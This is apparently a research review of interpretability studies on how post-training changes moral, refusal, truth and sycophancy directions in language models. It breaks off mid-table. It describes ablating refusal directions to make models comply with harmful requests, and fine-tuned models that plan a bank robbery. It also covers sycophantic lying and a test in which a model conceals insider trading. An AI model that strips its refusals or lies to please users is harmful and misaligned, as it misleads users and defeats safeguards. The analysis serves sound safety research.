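Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. For each of five foundations they wrote about 200 one-sentence scenarios, averaged the activations at the last token, and subtracted the average for scenarios about breaches of mere convention. They then projected Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation onto the resulting directions and measured the separation:

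$$\widetilde W_1 = \frac{W_1(A,B)}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $W_1$ is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the spread of scores within the groups. A value of 0.5 means, for example, that the scores of posts about care lie about half a standard deviation away from those of posts about convention.

The base models scored between 0.16 and 0.71 on the 35 combinations of model and foundation. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges from pretraining alone. But the structure is faint, with an average AUROC of 0.66 even in Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest separation. Each score comes from the best layer among those where the direction pointed the right way, which makes a positive result almost certain. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in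 a third of the layers.

Post-training changed the scores differently in different families:

| Model | Change in separation after post-training |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Care up by 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B | Sanctity up by 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five foundations down, by 0.09–0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, Qwen3-30B | Smaller changes, mostly down |

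Yu and colleagues took both scores at the layer where the base model did best. This puts the post-trained model at a disadvantage, so some of the decline in Qwen may come from the choice of layer. But the peak scores across all layers show a similar pattern, rising after post-training in Llama and Mistral and falling or staying about the same in Qwen2.5. Steering along a foundation's direction also changed answers to a moral questionnaire two to four times less in the post-trained Qwen models than in their base versions, while in Llama-3.1-8B the effect more than tripled.

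These scores measure how well each direction picks out its own foundation. Yu and colleagues also measured the separation between each pair of foundations. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models (0.06–0.27), so they were already close after pretraining. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the separation from authority was 0.82 for sanctity and 0.07 for loyalty.

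In three post-trained models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B), fairness joined loyalty and authority in a tight cluster, with each pair at most 0.29 apart. Yu and colleagues suspect that pretraining and post-training both reward compliance, which would tie these concerns together. Care and sanctity stayed separate. This looks more like selective change than a general merger, but the evidence for either is weak because the cluster involves only three of seven models and nobody had predicted it.

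In Olmo 3, it is clearer which stage of training moves the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed three of them through 25 pretraining and post-training checkpoints. The directions came from a set of short moral stories, fables and the ETHICS benchmark, one from each, and together they span a three-dimensional moral subspace. The cosine between this subspace and the finished base model's was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT lowered it to 0.757, an angle of about 41 degrees, and it stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through DPO and reinforcement learning.

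Reblitz-Richardson calls this a single rigid rotation, which would preserve the angles between moral concepts, as inheritance predicts. The evidence is that the cosine fell once and the number of dimensions stayed the same, but neither fact shows that the angles were preserved. The angle between two directions could shrink from 90 to 60 degrees while the subspace rotated, and the directions would still span two dimensions.

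The turn is also similar in size to one in Olmo 3's reasoning version, where Heidari and colleagues' direction for telling users from evaluators turned by 44 degrees at SFT and then barely moved. Because the two directions have little in common, the most likely explanation is that SFT changed the activations in general. In that case, the turn would tell us little about what SFT did to moral concepts.

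### Unpleasant is not the same as immoral

Another candidate for a general good-to-bad axis is emotional valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported that directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are arranged mainly by valence. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction of emotion directions in the base version of Gemma-2-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories, each conveying an emotion without naming it. To get each emotion's direction, Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

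| | Gemma-2-27B (base) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first axis | 26.7% | About 27% |
| Correlation of the first axis with human ratings of pleasantness | 0.72 | 0.81 |

So a base model can have a strong valence axis without any assistant training. Part of the axis is already present in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token at the input, where the correlation was 0.48.

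The rise from 0.72 to 0.81 can't be credited to post-training, because the two models also come from different developers and different families. Hollowell says that the comparison can't isolate any one of these differences. The correlation also depends on the layer. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, both post-trained. But with one of their two sets of stories, the correlation in Gemma fell from its peak to near zero within a few layers, a much larger change than the 0.09 gap between Hollowell's two models. Neither study compared a base model with its own post-trained version.

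Valence is also a poor measure of moral badness. Grief is unpleasant but not wrong, and gloating is wrong even though the person doing it enjoys it. Insults are unpleasant and flattery is pleasant, so toxicity and sycophancy would lie at opposite ends of a valence axis. They would lie at the same end of a moral axis, because an honest assistant should avoid both.

Suppose a model has one dimension for unpleasantness and another for moral badness. Toxicity is at (1, 1), sycophancy at (−1, 1) and grief at (1, 0). Post-training could then stretch either dimension:

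| | Toxicity and sycophancy | Toxicity and grief |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Badness doubles | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Unpleasantness doubles | −0.60 | 0.89 |

The merging hypothesis predicts the second row. In the third row, the model has only become more sensitive to how pleasant things are, and toxicity has moved toward grief and away from sycophancy. A study that compared only toxicity with threats could not tell these two cases apart, because toxicity and threats are both morally bad and unpleasant and would look close in either case.

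Yu and colleagues checked their scenarios for something similar with an automatic sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1. The loyalty scenarios averaged +0.21, the authority scenarios −0.19 and the breaches of convention +0.01. The moral scenarios therefore weren't uniformly more negative in their wording, which rules out the simplest explanation for the results. But the tool scores only wording, so it can miss how unpleasant a betrayal is when the description uses cheerful words. The model's representation of how unpleasant an event is could still contribute to the moral directions.

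### Truth directions carry over, refusal directions mostly don't

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared how post-training changes the truth and refusal directions. They computed the truth direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, using statements such as which country a city is in. They describe the cosines between the truth directions in the base, SFT and final versions of Llama-3.1-8B as high.

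A probe trained on the base model also worked about as well in the post-trained model as a "native" probe trained there. In Llama, the base probe classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly and the native probe 94.7%. On scientific facts, they scored 80.9% and 82.5%. The largest gap between the two probes across Llama and Mistral-7B was 4.7 points, in favor of the base probe. When Du and colleagues used the directions to make the models swap "true" and "false", the base direction's effect was within 0.04 of the native one's, on a scale where 1 is a complete swap.

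This direction tracks whether a model represents a statement in its input as true. It could stay the same through post-training even if the directions for lying and sycophancy changed.

For refusal, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They tried to suppress refusals of harmful requests by removing this direction from the post-trained model's activations, and to provoke refusals of harmless requests by adding it. The table gives the percentage of requests that each post-trained model refused:

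| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-1.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no change | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Harmful, own direction removed | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Harmful, base direction removed | 95% | 87% | 13% |
| Harmless requests, no change | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 100% | 75% | 68% |
| Harmless, base direction added | 8% | 9% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has limited use afterward. This fits Llama and Gemma well. But in Qwen, removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%. They count this as a failure, but it looks like a substantial success. If Qwen's developers had already mixed instruction data into pretraining, as Xu reports for the later Qwen 2.5, the base model may have learned something about refusing.

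The truth and refusal directions were also extracted differently, which complicates the contrast between them. The truth directions came from the same plain statements in every model, while the refusal directions came from requests in a chat template, or in an imitation of one for the base models. In Llama, the refusal direction also came from the fourth-last token in the base model but from the last token in the final model. Some of the difference in Llama may therefore be due to format and position. In Gemma, however, both refusal directions came from the same position, and the base direction still mostly failed.

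The evidence from Olmo 3 is firmer. Reblitz-Richardson's refusal directions from the base and post-trained models had a cosine of 0.155, or an angle of 81 degrees. Both directions had a split-half reliability of 0.99, so correcting for noise raises the cosine only to 0.156. Only 5% of comparable random directions would have a cosine above 0.070, which suggests that the base model has a weak precursor of refusal. This precursor settled into its final form over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, but its cosine with the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Post-training therefore produced a nearly new refusal direction, while it turned the same model's moral subspace by 41 degrees.

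### Recognizing harm and refusing it

An assistant that refuses a harmful request has to recognize the harm and decline to help. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that post-trained models represent harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal separately, at the end of the chat template, just before the answer begins. The 2026 paper extends that work to models whose refusals had weakened.

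Cao and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They froze the probes and applied them to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on ordinary data, such as general instructions, code and math problems. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

The frozen probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 at the last token of the request in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the gap between harmful and harmless requests, measured in standard deviations, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal and to 87% in the others. The gap shrank more in versions where compliance rose more (rank correlation −0.87).

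One request asked for instructions on robbing a bank. The probe at the end of the template scored it on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. The request scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B, which refused. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the score fell to 0.52 and the model started to plan the robbery. After fine-tuning on math problems, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

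Some of the change at the end of the template is unrelated to harm, since a probe for request length also lost part of its separation there, keeping 58% where refusal weakened and 72% where it didn't. The study also included no base models, and weakening refusal by fine-tuning isn't the reverse of post-training. Still, a model can clearly encode that a request is harmful and comply anyway.

How much refusal depends on moral content seems to vary between model families, so a finding that the two are separate in one model may not hold in another. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests on which the model's moral judgment differed and copied activations from one to the other, then copied only the part inside a moral subspace. In Olmo 3, that part reproduced 66% of the full copy's effect on moral judgment but only 24% of its effect on refusal. With 42 pairs, however, the 95% interval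 for a related measure of the gap included zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same part reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy at moral judgment from 75% to 60%, whereas Olmo's barely changed.

### When a toxicity direction includes refusal

A researcher might find a "toxicity" direction in a post-trained model by asking for toxic answers and subtracting the activations for ordinary answers from those for toxic ones. Because requests for toxic answers also push the model toward refusing, the direction may contain some refusal. The same goes for "evil", but rarely for sycophancy, since few models refuse to give compliments.

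Let $t$, $e$ and $f$ be the directions for the content of toxicity, evil and flattery, and $r$ the direction for refusal, all perpendicular and of length 1. If both harmful traits pick up an amount $q$ of refusal, the measured directions are $t + qr$, $e + qr$ and $f$, and the cosines are

$$\cos(t+qr,\; e+qr) = \frac{q^2}{1+q^2}, \qquad \cos(t+qr,\; f) = 0.$$

In a base model with only a weak precursor of refusal ($q = 0.2$), toxicity and evil have a cosine of 0.04. After post-training ($q = 1$), their cosine is 0.5. The content of all three traits is unchanged, but the harmful traits appear to have merged while flattery has stayed apart, which could be mistaken for selective change. A negative $q$ has the same effect if it is negative for both harmful traits.

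Discarding the model's refusals helps, but probably not enough. The bank-robbery request still scored 0.52, about halfway between harmless and harmful, when the model complied. A filter based only on the text would keep that answer, along with any remaining push toward refusal.

The risk also depends on which tokens the researcher takes the activations from. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses the last token of the prompt, where the refusal signal is strongest in a chat template. Persona vectors average activations over the tokens of the answer. Cao and colleagues' two positions both come before the answer, so their results don't show how much refusal signal such an average contains.

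One remedy is to subtract from each trait direction its projection onto the refusal direction, but this could also remove content that toxicity and evil share, and so hide a real merger of their directions. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, so it contains harmfulness too. In gpt-oss-20b, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 between the refusal and harm directions at the end of the request, because the two came from overlapping sets of examples. Within the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49.

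Subtracting the activations for harmful requests the model answers from those for harmful requests it refuses would give a cleaner refusal direction. Fine-tuned models like Cao and colleagues' allow another check, because their refusals vary while harmfulness can still be read from their activations. If the cosine between the toxicity and evil directions falls as refusal weakens, and cosines between unrelated concepts don't, refusal was probably making the two directions more similar.

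## Lying and sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of two kinds of dishonesty in base and post-trained models. In the Llama models they tested, sycophantic lying was closer to ordinary falsehood before post-training than after it, the opposite of what uniform merging would produce. This result is less certain than it appears, partly because they don't report how they prompted the base models, and partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviors that don't share a direction.

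### The two sets of lies

To study ordinary falsehood, Ying and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write about 600 true and 600 false claims of each of four types. The claims concern definitions (a triangle has three sides), facts about the world, logical inferences, or events in a story (Frodo carried the One Ring). The false claims include that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes and that Berlin is the capital of France. A fifth type, ethical truth, consists of 4,000 short descriptions of right and wrong conduct from an existing dataset. Claims of the first four types appear as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact, so the model under study processes false replies that it did not generate.

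Ying and colleagues collected sycophantic lies from the model's own answers. They asked it multiple-choice questions on science and technology, then asked again with a biography attached, such as that of a Stanford physics professor with a Princeton doctorate who believes the answer is (A). If the model switched from its earlier answer to the expert's, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. Llama-3.3-70B did this 8.5% of the time.

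Each lie has a paired control with the same biography and question, but in the control the expert prefers the answer the model already gave. The model therefore agrees with the user in both cases, which makes the contrast much tighter than the usual one between a flatterer and a blunt critic. A probe can't distinguish the lie from the control by detecting agreement, flattery or the topic, so it has to detect whether the answer conflicts with the model's earlier one.

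These answers may not be lies. Llama-3.3-70B deferred more often when its first answer had been uncertain or wrong, and a person who defers to a physicist on a physics question they were unsure about isn't lying. Ying and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions on which the model had put more than 50% probability on its first answer, and again using only those it had answered correctly. The results hardly changed. These filters remove the guesses, but a model that was 60% sure of its first answer could still have been persuaded that the new answer was true. If it was, a truth probe should classify the new answer as true, and we would learn nothing from poor transfer about how the model represents lies.

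The probes are logistic regressions on activations averaged over the answer's tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on.

### Transfer before and after post-training

The comparison of base and chat models uses probes trained on the four types other than ethics and tests them on sycophantic lies. The first column of numbers below comes from the paper, and the other two roughly translate it into more familiar quantities.

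| Model | Transfer AUROC | Gap between lies and controls, in standard deviations | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B and 8B, base | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Llama 70B, chat | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Llama 8B, chat | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

If the probe's scores for lies and for controls follow normal curves of equal width, the gap $g$ between their averages satisfies

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

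where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gap that a borrowed probe achieves also equals the gap that the best linear probe for sycophancy achieves, multiplied by the cosine between the two probes (with each dimension weighted by how much the activations vary within a group). The last column assumes that the best probe has an AUROC of 0.95 in every model, which corresponds to a gap of 2.33.

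On these assumptions, the directions for sycophantic lying and ordinary falsehood were about 67 degrees apart in the base models, where transfer between them was already weak. Post-training increased the angle to around 80 degrees, closing more than half of the gap to a right angle.

The pattern also held in Llama-3.2-3B, and when probes were trained on sycophantic lies and tested on ordinary truth instead of the reverse. The probes' directions were also more similar in the base models, but this adds little evidence because the Mahalanobis cosine nearly determines transfer. Ying and colleagues also plotted transfer at every layer they examined, and it was consistently better in the base models, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a particular layer.

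Noise is an unlikely explanation as well, since it would tend to make the base models' directions look further apart, not closer together.

Post-training probably moved the direction for sycophantic lying rather than the one for ordinary truth, because Du and colleagues found that truth probes trained on base Llama-3.1-8B work almost as well on the post-trained model. We would expect this selective change if raters punish plain errors but let agreeable ones through. Ying and colleagues had found that truth probes failed on sycophancy in chat models and wanted to know where the failure came from, so they weren't testing that prediction.

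### The missing details

The paper's main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and "corresponding base models". But no base version of Llama 3.3 seems to exist, since Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* model card lists only the instruction-tuned release. The card's metadata, reproduced on PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* page, gives Llama-3.1-70B as the base. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, also treats the two releases as sharing base weights. So the 70B base was almost certainly Llama-3.1-70B, which makes the comparison between the base and instruct models fair.

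A bigger gap is that Ying and colleagues don't say whether they gave the base models the conversations in a chat template or in plain text. Either choice could affect transfer.

The most serious omission is that the paper describes the sycophantic lies as sampled from the model under study but doesn't say whether each base model produced its own set. If the base models were given the chat models' answers, a wrong answer would be just a false claim in a text, much like the claim about Berlin, and a truth probe should transfer fairly well. The chat model, however, is processing an answer that it gave itself under the expert's influence. Some of the drop from 0.74 to 0.62 could come from this difference in who generated the answers.

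If each base model instead wrote its own answers, the two sets of lies cover different questions, and base models may not give in to the user often enough to fill a dataset. The four-cell design, which runs both models on both models' texts, would distinguish these possibilities.

### The Qwen models and the penalty

In Qwen-2.5-7B and 14B, the drop in alignment appeared only when Ying and colleagues raised the penalty on the probe's weights from $10^{-4}$ to 1. A skeptic would call this a weak replication, since the penalty is ten thousand times the standard one. The detailed results for all the models, which the headline comparison is meant to summarize, also used a penalty of 1, so it is unclear how much even the Llama figures depend on that setting.

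The stronger penalty can also be defended, however. With thousands of dimensions and only a few thousand examples, a lightly penalized probe can separate its training data using details that hardly vary and don't generalize. As the penalty grows, the probe's weights turn toward the difference between the two averages, as in a persona vector. A strongly penalized probe is therefore closer to what most of the literature means by a trait direction, although a penalty of 1 may fall well short of that limit. A plot of the base-chat difference at every penalty would settle the question.

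Qwen may also be a poor model for studying the effect. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong guess, turned a right answer into a wrong one in five model families. The base version of Qwen-2.5-7B switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 5,580 times, and the instruct version about 3,680 times. In the other four families, the base models' totals were 0.2–3.9% of the instruct models'. Qwen's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter pretraining data and write some of it, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the difference. If the Qwen base model already behaves partly like an assistant, we should expect post-training to change it less.

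### A direction common to all the lies

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all of their datasets together, and it did about as well on each kind of falsehood as a probe trained on that kind alone. They then removed its direction from the activations of the 70B chat model, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until they had five orthogonal general directions. The first direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical claims and 1.00 on a test in which the model conceals insider trading.

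Removing these five directions, along with others that only some of the datasets shared, still left directions that worked for one kind of falsehood and were near chance for the rest. So the same chat model has both general and specific directions.

This does not necessarily show the shared component that the merging hypothesis needs. Suppose two kinds of lie have perpendicular directions, and that lies and truths of each kind lie 4 standard deviations apart along their own direction. A probe for either kind has an AUROC of 0.998 on its own kind and 0.5 on the other. Adding the two directions gives a probe with an AUROC of 0.977 on both, although the directions have no component in common. Ying and colleagues also raise this possibility.

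The five perpendicular general directions are some evidence against the idea that a general direction is a sum of specific ones. If each kind of lie had only one direction, any two sums that worked for all kinds would overlap, so they could not be perpendicular. But each dataset also had several specific directions, and several directions per kind of lie would be enough to build several perpendicular sums.

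More importantly, this analysis covers only the chat model, so it can't tell us whether post-training enlarged a shared component.

### Does the geometry explain the flattery?

Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. On this explanation, the model would no longer represent sycophantic lies as ordinary falsehoods, so whatever keeps it from stating those would not prevent sycophantic lies.

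This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that raters reward agreement, so the model agrees more, and the geometry changes as a by-product. The comparison doesn't favor either explanation, because the behavior and the geometry both changed over the same training.

Their steering experiment doesn't help much, because its questions didn't include a user's opinion, so they never measured whether the model would give in to one. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along general and specific truth directions and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions improved the preference slightly on average (by 0.05 in log probability, or about 5% in the ratio of the two probabilities). The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it by more than that.

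Pandey provides some of the missing evidence, and it is unfavorable. He used DPO on a thousand preference pairs to train two chat models to stop agreeing with users' false beliefs, and trained controls on neutral pairs. The sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but the transfer AUROC between sycophancy and lying changed by less than 0.026 in both. A shift as large as Llama 70B's (0.12) would have been easy to see.

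He also compared the post-trained Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 at 70B. Sycophancy dropped from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3. He then compared the attention heads most involved in sycophancy with those most involved in lying. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.) The two behaviors shared 57 of their top 72 heads in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3. So training can change how often a model gives in by a factor of ten with little change in these measures of separation.

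This doesn't refute Ying and colleagues, because DPO on a thousand pairs is far less training than full post-training, and all of these models were already assistants before the DPO. Pandey's sycophancy direction also measures something different, as explained below.

A proper causal test would change the geometry and leave the rest of the model alone. One could take a chat model, rotate the component specific to sycophantic lies back toward its position in the base model, and see whether the model gives in to users less often. Rotating it by the same angle in an unrelated direction would be the control. An easier check would be to run Ying and colleagues' transfer test on the two Llama releases that Pandey compared, which share a base model. If separation causes sycophancy, transfer should be clearly worse in the older release, which is far more sycophantic.

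### Stronger opinion heads after post-training

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the components that make a model agree with a user's wrong answer. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user stated a wrong answer. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the user's answer into the run with it, and measured how far the right answer recovered, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

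Attention heads in the first half of the network carry the user's opinion to the last token of the prompt. Later heads retrieve the answer from the list of options whether or not the prompt contains an opinion, but when it does, they retrieve the wrong answer. Replacing the output of four early heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

To find out where this mechanism comes from, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base model. For a base model, the "I" in "I believe the answer is (B)" has no fixed referent, so they inserted the statement "The answer is (B)." in both models instead. Many comparisons of base and chat models omit this kind of control.

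| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads found in both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, instruct against base | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect in base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect in instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The averages are for ten heads of each kind. Choosing the ten early heads that are strongest in the instruct model exaggerates the difference between it and the base model. The slope across all early heads suggests a smaller increase, of a third, but noise in the base model's figures lowers the slope. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the spreads, which is about 2.0 for the early heads and 1.05 for the late ones, so a doubling for the early heads looks about right.

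Post-training seems to have strengthened only the parts that carry opinions, which the base model already had. I consider this tentative for the base model, because it may simply repeat the answer when the text has just stated "The answer is (B)." Chen and colleagues ruled out ordinary copying in the instruct model. For instance, when they described the wrong answer instead of naming it, the same heads still carried the opinion. The two runs also differed in that only the instruct model had a chat template.

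None of this measures an angle. A head can write twice as strongly in exactly the same direction. But stronger opinion heads could change the angle between sycophancy and falsehood indirectly. Let $t$ be the direction for ordinary falsehood and $o$ the opinion signal, perpendicular and both of length 1, and suppose a researcher's sycophancy direction is $t + k\,o$. Then

$$\cos(t + k\,o,\; t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}},$$

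which falls from 0.71 to 0.45 when $k$ doubles from 1 to 2. Sycophancy would move away from falsehood although neither $t$ nor $o$ had turned. This would affect any study that contrasts giving in with answering when no opinion is present. It is a less likely explanation for Ying and colleagues' result, because the user states an opinion in their controls too, and most of $o$ should cancel.

Gupta and colleagues found a more drastic version of the same change. They took prompts on which the instruct model gave in to a misleading cue and prompts on which it resisted, and tested whether a base model's activations also separated the two groups. When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, the average AUROC, excluding Qwen, was 0.83 in the instruct models and 0.70 in the base models. The base models' average fell to 0.54 when the suggestion was deleted from the prompt, so most of their signal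 came from the suggestion rather than the difficulty of the question. For five other cues, such as irrelevant facts and wrongly solved examples, the base models had almost no such signal. Across the cues, the cosine similarity between the base and instruct directions was only 0.04–0.10.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning largely shapes the susceptibility. This fits an early LessWrong post, *understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, in which sycophantic and other answers formed clearer clusters in the chat version of Llama-2-7B than in its base version.

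Noise probably accounts for part of the low cosines, since the signal is barely present in the base activations. The low counts of changed answers are also hard to interpret. Base and instruct models got identical prompts, built with the instruct model's tokenizer, and a case counted only if the model answered correctly without the cue. If the format makes a base model answer fewer questions correctly, fewer of its answers can count as changed. Gupta and colleagues recorded 11 changed answers in base Llama-3.1-8B and about 5,950 in the instruct version, but Chen and colleagues, who used plain text, found enough sycophantic answers from the same base model to map its attention heads.

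### Which sycophancy, and which lie

Pandey found a much stronger link between sycophancy and lying than Ying and colleagues did. His sycophancy probes detected false statements with a transfer AUROC of 0.83–0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine similarity between individual attention heads' outputs on the two tasks was 0.43–0.81.

The two studies use different contrasts. Pandey compares prompts in which the user states a wrong belief with prompts in which the user is right, and reads the activations before the model answers. His direction therefore reflects the user's error, whether or not the model then agrees. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of the heads he identified. As expected, his direction resembles the one for false statements. Ying and colleagues read the activations during the answer, after the model has given in to the user.

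Pandey's best evidence is that silencing the heads that sycophancy and lying share in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but left factual accuracy at about 70%. He takes this to mean that the model detects the error and agrees anyway. In Chen and colleagues' account, the model is closer to being misled, because the user's opinion leads the model to retrieve the wrong answer. Sycophantic agreement is much like a lie only on Pandey's account, though both accounts could be true of different heads in the same model.

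Other kinds of sycophancy come apart further:

- Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement.
- Agreeing with a contested opinion, where there is no fact to get wrong, uses many of the same heads as factual sycophancy in Pandey's models, but the direction had a cosine below 0.14 with the one for factual error.
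- Doubt without an alternative ("Are you sure?") shares only four of its ten strongest early heads with a stated opinion in Chen and colleagues' study. Some of the others work by suppressing the right answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied this kind of reversal and found little overlap with known truth directions.

A direction can also be too broad. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering with a sycophancy direction made a model less willing to affirm that the earth is round, evidently because the direction represented agreement in general. Ying and colleagues' paired controls guard against this.

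"Deception" has the same problem. A model that states falsehoods because the prompt tells it to is following instructions, which post-training rewards. Pandey ranked attention heads separately for instructed lying and for sycophancy, and the two rankings shared from 25% of their top heads in Phi-4 to 74% in Qwen3-8B. In Ying and colleagues' data, a probe trained on conversations that ask for dishonesty partly reversed the ranking of ordinary true and false statements. A study that extracts its deception direction by telling the model to deceive could easily reach a different conclusion from one that uses unprompted deception.

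The choice of subtype can even produce a change where there is none. Suppose giving in has a cosine of 0.6 with falsehood, praise is perpendicular to both, and a researcher's "sycophantic" answers mix the two. If a fraction $p$ of the direction comes from praise, its cosine with falsehood is

$$\frac{0.6\,(1-p)}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}.$$

Suppose the base model's sycophantic responses mostly give in to the user ($p = 0.2$), while the post-trained model's mostly praise the user excessively ($p = 0.8$). The cosine between the sycophancy and lying directions drops from 0.58 to 0.15. The researcher would then report that post-training separated sycophancy from lying, although only the kind of sycophancy the model produced had changed.

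## The Assistant Axis and the layout of trait space

Testing whether a single axis runs from good assistant to villain requires mapping many traits and characters at once, rather than comparing two traits. Lu and colleagues mapped 275 characters and 240 traits in three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the default assistant. But those least like the assistant tended to be bards and ghosts rather than liars and bullies. The study's comparison with a base model covered the characters but not the traits.

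### How the axis is computed

The characters range from consultants and tutors to pirates, ghosts and whales. For each character, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model then labeled each answer as full role-play, in which the model never mentions being an AI; partial role-play, in which it still calls itself an AI but shows some of the character's attributes; or no role-play. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers with no role-play and averaged the middle layer's activations separately over the full and partial role-play answers. One character can therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

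They subtracted the average of all these vectors and ran principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which the vectors vary most. It took 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, so the characters don't lie along a single line in any model. But the first component was much the same in all three, with the characters' positions on it correlating above 0.92 for every pair of models. Engineers, evaluators and consultants were at one end. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but less so in Gemma (below 0.61).

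The default assistant's vector came from the same questions, asked with a neutral system prompt or none. It wasn't used to compute the components, so the computation didn't force it to an extreme. On the first component, its distance from one end of the characters' range was at most 3% of that range. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

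$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar h_i,$$

where the sum runs over the $N$ fully role-played characters. This definition alone puts the assistant at one end, just as a "pirate axis" computed the same way would have the pirate at one end. What makes the Assistant Axis more than a definition is its resemblance to the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

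Because some vectors come from partial role-play, the first component may partly separate answers in the assistant's own voice from answers in character, whatever the character is. Qwen had 463 vectors for 275 characters, so at least 188 vectors came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. For Llama, at least 102 of 377 vectors did. Repeating the analysis with only the fully role-played characters would show how much partial role-play affects the first component.

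### Is the far end a villain?

To map traits, Lu and colleagues subtracted the answers under prompts that discouraged a trait from those under prompts that encouraged it. They didn't subtract the default assistant from anything, so it can't have created a shared axis here, as a common reference would. The table shows the characters and traits at the end of the first component farthest from the assistant.

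| Model | Characters | Traits |
|---|---|---|
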